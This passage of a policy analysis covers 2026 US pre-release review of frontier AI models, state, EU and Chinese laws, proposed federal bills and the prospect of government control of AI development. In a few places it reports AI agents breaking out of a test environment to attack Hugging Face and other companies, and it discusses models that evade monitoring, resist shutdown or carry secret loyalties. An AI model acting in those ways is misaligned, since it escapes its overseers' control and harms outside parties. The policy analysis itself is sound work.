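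OpenAI complained that this kind of access process kept good tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary users, and said it shouldn't become the "long-term default". But it called the limited preview the best route to a wider launch, and its executives could see what had happened to a competitor that launched first.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they finished on time, on 1 August. The White House official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended a briefing on 4 August. Even the largest developers had not seen the details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

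Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had decided not to publish the framework and that only participating companies would receive the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the companies at the briefing agreed to this. Officials had still not released the framework by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, or by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what the public didn't know.

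Most of what outsiders know comes from the order and people at the briefing. A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the White House and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. The order doesn't specify who runs the tests day to day. CAISI ran them for GPT-5.6, and Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

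Models with downloadable weights are exempt for now. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering whether to include these models. The exemption is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models before release, because nobody can recall published weights.

It is also unclear whether developers in the framework may still share models with foreign governments, a question Conner raises. The UK's AI Security Institute has provided some of the best independent evidence on Anthropic's models. If the framework made the institute's work harder, outsiders would have to rely more on the developers and on US officials who may not publish what they find.

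On 29 September, the administration added another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. Gan doubts that these will slow the race. The accord's milestones date from 3 December, too late to have affected any of the year's big releases.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Under de facto licensing, a developer in practice needs government consent to release a model, though no statute requires it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that such a system now exists. He argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone. The government set a secret standard, helped decide who got early access, punished one developer and then told another when it could launch.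 In his view, OpenAI's consent means little because the company had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models.

People with different politics agree with him. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, describes an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" because officials have used existing powers in new ways.

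The review is at least close to compulsory, because officials have mentioned a penalty for staying out, although the White House says that it is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, Kessler testified that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

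A rough calculation shows how strong the threat was. OpenAI waited 13 days, and Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, was unavailable for 19. A company that cared only about days of lost sales would agree to wait if it thought refusing carried more than about a 68% chance (13 ÷ 19) of a similar shutdown. That is a high threshold, but when OpenAI agreed to wait, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks and nobody outside the government knew when it would return. If OpenAI feared a two-month shutdown, a chance of a little over 20% would have been enough. A sudden shutdown also does more damage than a postponed launch, because customers have already built the model into their work.

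Conner worries most about abuse. No public rule would stop an administration from naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. It could delay one company's model while approving another from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. These cases are hypothetical, but the concern about favouritism is reasonable because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when Commerce acted against it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly thought the order's trusted partner provision could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

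OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to wait, which is some evidence that the government wasn't simply acting on a grudge. Conner himself accepts that another president might also have acted against Mythos, and that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to create that power, with disclosure requirements and court review of any decision to use it.

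Anthropic's position is close to his. On the night of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process for future model releases". Both companies objected mainly to officials improvising the rules.

### Five questions about the review

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) concedes that governments have good reason to examine frontier models before release, as they have long done with other technologies that have military uses. She would judge the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it.

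| De Mooy's question | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | It is closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk; the exact threshold is classified |
| How long can the review last? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; no public rule on extensions |
| Who gets early access? | Developers and officials choose together, without public criteria |
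| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No public procedure, and the order itself creates no rights that a court could enforce |
| What will the public learn? | Very little so far; officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments |

Secrecy isn't a good reason for all of these gaps. For decades, the US government published the length of encryption key that triggered export controls while it kept its code-breaking methods secret. De Mooy thinks it could likewise announce which abilities bring an AI model under review. The tests could stay classified so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them.

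A simpler option would be to review every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, as some earlier rules proposed. Developers can calculate how much a model will use before training starts. But fine-tuning and other cheap methods can make a model much more dangerous after training, so De Mooy would use computing power only to decide which models to examine more closely.

De Mooy's most important proposal is that if the government hasn't finished its review within the 30 days, the developer should be free to launch unless officials name a legal power and give written reasons for a restriction. The government would then have to make a case that the company could appeal, whereas in an open-ended review the company has to keep asking for an answer.

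A fixed 30-day deadline might not leave enough time to test a dangerous model, since GPT-4 needed longer. But officials who had found a warning sign by then could put it in writing, and if they had found nothing, it isn't obvious why the public should wait.

### Who benefits from secret rules?

On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that the public should know the standards and how the process works. They also warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

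Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. A company that knows the rules can prepare its tests and documents while it trains a model, whereas one that doesn't may learn only after training that it needs a review. The resulting month's delay matters if the company is only a few months behind the market leaders.

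At the moment, though, the review mostly burdens the leading developers. A small developer whose model is well behind the frontier doesn't need one, and neither does anyone who publishes the model's weights. The disadvantage falls on a fairly narrow group, the companies about to reach the frontier with a closed model. Investors might well hesitate to fund such a company if neither they nor the company can find out what the government will demand.

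Secrecy may do more harm among the developers' customers. About 100 organisations were on the list for approved access in early August, according to De Mooy. Suppose two security companies sell similar services, and only one is on the list. Before a new model is released publicly, that company can use it to look for flaws and tell clients that its competitor doesn't have it. The competitor has no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. Foreign companies have a bigger problem, since the June directive showed that they can lose access to a model overnight because of where their employees come from.

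### Releases since August

If developers now need the government's consent, some later launches might show signs of it, but the companies themselves caused the clearest delays since August.

| Model | What happened | Known reason for any delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released on 3 September | OpenAI spent four weeks on its own safety assessment |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released on 22 September | No delay known |
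| GPT-6.1 Astra | Rollout halted on 28 September | OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Released in early November | No delay known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in mid-November | No delay known |

Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, but OpenAI put it on general sale without a public dispute with the government. This suggests that officials do not stop every model that frightens them. They may have been satisfied with the safeguards, or the framework may have given both sides a procedure that they lacked in June.

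The record can't settle the question, because a review can influence a launch without delaying it. A 30-day government review of Astra could have run almost entirely alongside OpenAI's own four-week assessment without visibly delaying the launch. The delay to GPT-5.6 became public because OpenAI had planned an open launch and said that officials had asked it to wait. A developer that expects a review can allow time for it before announcing a launch date.

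The term "de facto licensing" therefore fits the events of June and July better than those of the autumn. In June, one company lost its models and another waited until officials were satisfied. The threat has remained since then, but nobody outside the process can tell how often it changes a decision. De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Publishing these would help, and wouldn't reveal how the tests work.

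## What can the law require before release?

The US government took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 using export-control law, which Congress had not written for AI releases. Lawmakers elsewhere have written rules specifically for such releases. California requires developers to publish how they assess their models' dangers. The EU also requires them to reduce those dangers, and China doesn't let companies offer a chatbot to the public until regulators have assessed it. The main bills in the US Congress would copy much of California's law and add a power to stop a model in an emergency.

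### Laws already in force

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers of frontier models, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| At what capability? | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | None; the test is possible influence on public opinion |
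| What must happen before release? | Publish a safety report by launch day | Test the model and reduce serious risks | Security assessment and filing |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, for large developers | Unclear | No |
| Who can block a model? | Nobody | The European Commission, mostly after launch | Regulators, by withholding approval |
| What appeal exists? | Ordinary defence in court against a penalty | The EU's Court of Justice | None in the measures themselves |

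An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Both thresholds use the number of operations in a model's training as a rough substitute for measuring what the model can do.

#### California

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also cover the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Every three months, the developer sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

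California can't stop a launch under this law. A developer that finds a serious danger, describes it honestly and follows its own framework may release the model the same day. If a developer breaks the law, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

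The law makes a voluntary promise partly binding. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause would have been legal under these rules.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers settle on stricter rules. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives officials some means of checking. But after the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

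This year's events show why incident reporting needs attention. *California SB 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but it counts losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, or when Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but unless that clause applied, the law probably didn't require a report in either case.

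#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will.

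Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models put on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, and Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

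So a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch, but launching carelessly carries a larger financial risk than in California. The Act's treatment of internal use is less clear. It generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but its preamble suggests that the rules should always apply to models with systemic risk.

#### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. Article 2 exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer can use a powerful model internally without meeting these requirements.

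Article 17 doesn't mention a licence, but *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how the process became a licensing system. Regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". Loesel, who works at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, presents this history as a warning to Americans. It is less useful for judging whether an approval system would catch a model that is good at hacking, because Chinese regulators are also checking models' political output.

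### What the US bills would add

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), its safety rules would have applied to developers of frontier models with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The rules resembled the state laws but had much larger penalties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million.

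The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Consumer groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected, while software industry associations supported it. Because the draft covered subjects from teacher training to cybersecurity, it would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

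| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for the biggest spenders | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology | Frontier developers |
| At what capability? | More than 10²⁶ operations | Computing power worth more than $100 million | The most powerful models |
| What must happen before release? | Publish a safety report by launch day | Nothing specific, but the company must be able to shut the system down | Test the model and publish the findings |
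| Does internal use count? | Yes | Probably not, if no customer uses the system | Yes |
| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What appeal exists? | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | A petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | The government has to go to court first |

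#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. All of them would have to publish a risk report by the time they release a new frontier model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department.

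The yearly audit would check whether a company followed its own framework. The licensed auditor would have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The licensed auditor would have to report at least every six months. OpenAI put three flagship models on general sale between July and mid-November 2026, so a developer could launch several models between two reports. But if the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

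Developers would also have 72 hours to report losing control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would close the most obvious gap in California's law, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

The Secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Ignoring an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, which is only about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. Executives who wilfully ignored an order could also be imprisoned for up to ten years.

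#### How the June shutdown might have gone

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The FRONTIER Act would have required it to do so, and to say what Anthropic could do to fix the problem. Lutnick would also have had to notify Congress within three days, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the government would have had to justify the order.

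But the procedure can be slow. The Secretary has up to 30 days to decide after a developer asks for a hearing, and the provisional order can continue for seven more days. Even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, its models could have stayed offline for 37 days, almost twice as long as the real shutdown. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could have reviewed the order until it became final.

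Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models had been shown to find the same software flaws, might also have failed. The bill excludes information that people can already get, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A Secretary could argue that help from a competitor's model doesn't count.

The bill would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised orders, but officials could still say they were restricting foreign access to sensitive technology, as they did in June, and deny that they were acting on such a risk. The developer could sue immediately, and a judge would have to decide what the officials' real reason was.

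#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large companies to be able to cut off users or shut down a system completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident, such as when a system resists being turned off or causes at least ten deaths. A reported jailbreak isn't among the listed incidents, so the bill probably would not have allowed the June shutdown.

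A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and a request the Secretary didn't answer within five days would count as denied. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiry date for an order.

The list of incidents excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied. The government could reply that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. A law written for runaway AI should probably settle this in advance, since developers often use tests to try out a new model's most dangerous abilities.

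#### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. As in the FRONTIER Act, the danger would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's bill would cover only danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

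The bigger difference is that the Commerce Department couldn't stop a model by itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act in its place. Anthropic would have benefited from this rule in June, when officials gave it only verbal evidence. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so going to court needn't cause a long delay. But a judge with no technical training might have to decide overnight whether a classified test result means a catastrophe is imminent.

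Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The proposal would override some state laws, as the House bill would, although Anthropic had said in June that any such provision should be narrow. The company later called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in October.

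Under all three proposals, a developer can release a model unless somebody intervenes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill as introduced, an auditor could find a developer's safeguards inadequate and recommend changes, but officials couldn't use the emergency power unless the danger was imminent.

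### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The new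 version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems build new models with little human involvement.

That change could win over Democrats who want to protect state laws, but it could lose Republicans and companies that want one national rule. Trahan would struggle to pass the bill without Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If President Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need 67 senators and about 290 House members to override him.

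*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that senators' talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by late September. Some Republicans are still interested. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

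Lieu plans to push for his kill-switch bill again. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much stricter rules that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. But as of 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among lawmakers on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

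### Should developers need approval?

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centrist think tank, points out in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. He considers this the most important decision, and wants a mandatory review of frontier models and a ban on releasing those that fail.

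Sexton's first reason is that developers can withdraw from a voluntary review. No leading developer is publicly known to have done so, and the threat of export controls gives developers a strong reason to stay. But that threat depends on who is in office. A company could withdraw under a friendlier administration, perhaps just when a rival was about to launch.

Sexton also argues that CAISI, the government's testing centre, can't do its job on $15 million a year. He wants a budget of at least $100 million. Anthropic spent $15 million on computing power about every seven hours in the first half of 2026. CAISI doesn't have to match the developers' spending, because testing is far cheaper than training and developers can lend it computing power. But relying on a developer's computing power would make CAISI less independent.

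CAISI or licensed private auditors could carry out the review. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but it belongs to the executive branch and is exposed to political pressure. Private auditors would be less exposed to that pressure, but developers would pay them, and a company might look for the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by taking away an auditor's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. That gives auditors a reason to be strict, but the penalty might come only after something has gone wrong.

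Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, opposes any requirement for approval. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he argues that developers release new models every few months, while government reviews take much longer, as with the five to nine years for the safety review of new aircraft. He expects attackers to turn to foreign models in the meantime, so the requirement would burden American companies without much gain in safety. He would rather fix the insecure software that attackers exploit.

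The aircraft comparison probably overstates the delay. OpenAI waited 13 days to release GPT-5.6 widely while officials tested it, and the executive order allows 30 days. A legal deadline could keep reviews about that short. Castro makes a good point about software, but fixing software seems to take time as well as effort, since maintainers in Project Glasswing couldn't keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reported. A short delay before release can give maintainers some of that time.

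Loesel is more worried about what officials might demand in return for approval. An administration might begin by asking a developer to show that its model won't help build cyberweapons. A later one might ask why the model's answers contradict federal policy. A company losing sales every day has a strong reason to give in, and the public might never hear about it.

Castro and Loesel wrote before June, when officials took two models off the market although no approval law was in place. The removals support their fear of how governments use such power but weaken the case for leaving the law as it is. Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto in practice and a statute would at least make it more predictable.

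Even so, an approval requirement would create more opportunities for pressure than an emergency power would. Officials could use an emergency power only when they were willing to claim that a catastrophe was close. If every frontier model needed approval, they could ask for favours every time a developer wanted to launch one. OpenAI alone released or prepared to release four flagship models between July and November.

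A law could require developers to submit a model without requiring them to wait for permission. It could apply De Mooy's 30-day deadline to a mandatory review, so that a developer could launch on the 31st day unless officials had blocked the model in writing. But an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default, so this design depends on the larger budget that Sexton wants. Castro also supports more money for CAISI, so funding is one of the easier parts of the dispute to settle.

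### Is an AI model like a new drug?

In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a requirement that advanced AI be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro rejects the comparison because AI models produce information, and the United States doesn't normally require government approval before people publish something. That is a good reason to keep officials from regulating the opinions in a model's output, but it is less convincing for a model that can break into a computer network by itself, because breaking in goes beyond producing information.

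The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because it is harder to decide what to test in an AI model. In a drug trial, doctors give a fixed substance to people with a particular illness and compare their recoveries and side effects with those of similar people who didn't get it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and customers can connect it to tools that its testers never tried. OpenAI gave this as one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

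Nobody can run a controlled trial that exposes hospitals to attackers using a new model, so testers have to measure what the model can do in a simulation and then estimate what criminals would do with it. The results can give good reason to block a model, but they can't prove that it is safe. A workable law would therefore name a few dangerous abilities and require tests for them.

In one respect, the case for review is stronger for AI than for drugs. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient, who can discuss them with a doctor and refuse the drug. If criminals use a model to attack a power company, the people who lose electricity never chose to use the model.

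Drugs also change much more slowly than AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. If GPT-5.6 had entered a review of that length in late June 2026, the review would have ended in late April 2027. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had already released two stronger flagship models. Sexton accepts that agencies like the FDA can be too slow, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

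A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or let customers fine-tune it. The FRONTIER Act would require a new safety report after a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This requirement is workable because the developer can publish the report on launch day. If each such change needed approval, developers might put off small improvements, including safety fixes, to avoid another review.

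The last difference is how easily someone can undo a mistake. When a drug turns out to be harmful, the manufacturer can recall the remaining pills but not those that patients have already taken. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can therefore correct some mistakes faster than a drug company, which makes approval before launch less necessary. But it can't take back an exploit that the model has already written, and a single exploit may be enough for an attack.

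A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the model. The argument for requiring approval before release is therefore strongest for downloadable models with new and dangerous abilities, and weakest for minor updates to models that the developer can switch off.

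## Could a government take over the strongest models?

Even a strict approval law would leave companies in charge of building AI models. A government that wanted more control could take over development, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. It could also order private developers to supply what it needs, or become such an important customer that they accept its terms. The US government has not taken over a frontier developer, but in February 2026 it threatened to compel Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, and it shut the company out of defence work when Anthropic refused.

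### Will governments leave superintelligence to companies?

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to act late and suddenly, as they did when Covid spread in early 2020.

The argument begins with military power. Superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) could design new weapons and defeat existing defences, so a lead of a few months might decide a war. A government that believed this would not leave the technology to a start-up. Aschenbrenner thought something frightening, such as AI that hacks critical systems by itself, would convince officials around 2026 or 2027. Claude Mythos Preview came close to that in April 2026, and two months later the government was restricting who could use Anthropic's models. These events support the prediction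 that officials would step in, but they don't yet support the claim that AI will make the US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.

Aschenbrenner also argues that no private company can protect its weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Government protection would mean strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and less freedom for researchers to leave. The accidental leak about Mythos Preview shows that a leading developer can make basic mistakes, but a government project would have some of the same weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing parts could put Chinese sabotage devices into its own data centres, and that moving the supply chains home would take years.

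Aschenbrenner also argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and constitutions have restrained armies for centuries. The Pentagon used a similar argument in 2026 when it refused to let a company's terms of service limit military operations. But a federal judge later found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. The courts did act as a check in that case, though it took them six months.

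On safety, Aschenbrenner doubts that competing companies would give up part of their lead to fix a dangerous model, and he thinks regulation would be too slow. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause supports his doubt about companies. Anthropic's later training delay and OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra count against it, since neither company needed a government to take control. A government afraid of losing to China might also hurry, and Aschenbrenner admits he has little confidence that officials would handle these decisions well.

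Finally, Aschenbrenner wants democracies to pool their efforts and offer a share of the benefits to other countries that give up their own superintelligence projects. Only governments can make such an agreement. The United States has done little to build that coalition. Its June export-control order treated British and Canadian users of Anthropic's models the same as Chinese users.

The prediction could come true without the government owning anything. Aschenbrenner suggests that developers might work with the Pentagon as the aircraft maker Boeing does, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture. Private companies could sell civilian applications once the most dangerous period had passed. The developers have not merged, and the deadline is still a year or two away. The prediction is also defined so loosely that closer defence contracts and classified testing might fulfil it. The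 events of 2026 therefore support the prediction of government involvement much better than the prediction of a single national project.

### Would one project be safer than several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, finds that the effects of merging Western AGI projects depend on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams within the project might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition, because rivals have reasons to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might slow several companies down without forcing them to merge.

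The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling its chips adds three months to its lead. It could spend those three months on safety and still be six months ahead. But China might merge its own developers in response and gain three months too. A large American project could also lose time to bureaucracy, produce fewer new ideas or provoke a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

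A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. It might not be easier to protect if it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies would have. The government could instead provide security for several companies, or require them to meet a high standard at their own expense.

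Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. Competing developers have to sell good models to keep their customers, so the public gets access to models close to the best. A single project could keep its strongest model for itself and the government. Fewer outside experts would also be able to discover a secret loyalty, meaning that someone has trained a system to serve a particular person or group without others knowing. In the worst case, a small group could use such a system to seize power permanently.

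A project could reduce this danger by letting many companies fine-tune its models and sell access to them. The law could also limit its political lobbying and require it to disclose what its systems can do. But its leaders might ignore these rules once they had enough power. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it thinks how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

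Forethought doesn't consider a merger inevitable either. If training a model costs $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion in total, two developers can each train a model, split the revenue and still make a profit. But if price competition reduced the total to $150 billion, each would lose $25 billion and one might have to leave the market. The economic pressure towards a single developer could therefore be stronger than Forethought suggests, although antitrust law discourages mergers.

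### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government and Anthropic fell out. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

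That autumn, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

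Both sides had a point. Elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation takes part of that decision away from them. But the law may permit something only because legislators did not foresee it. A company that knows its product will fail at a task also has good reason not to sell it for that task.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

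The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put government orders first when national defence requires it, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. An order giving the Pentagon priority access to scarce computing power would fit this purpose fairly well.

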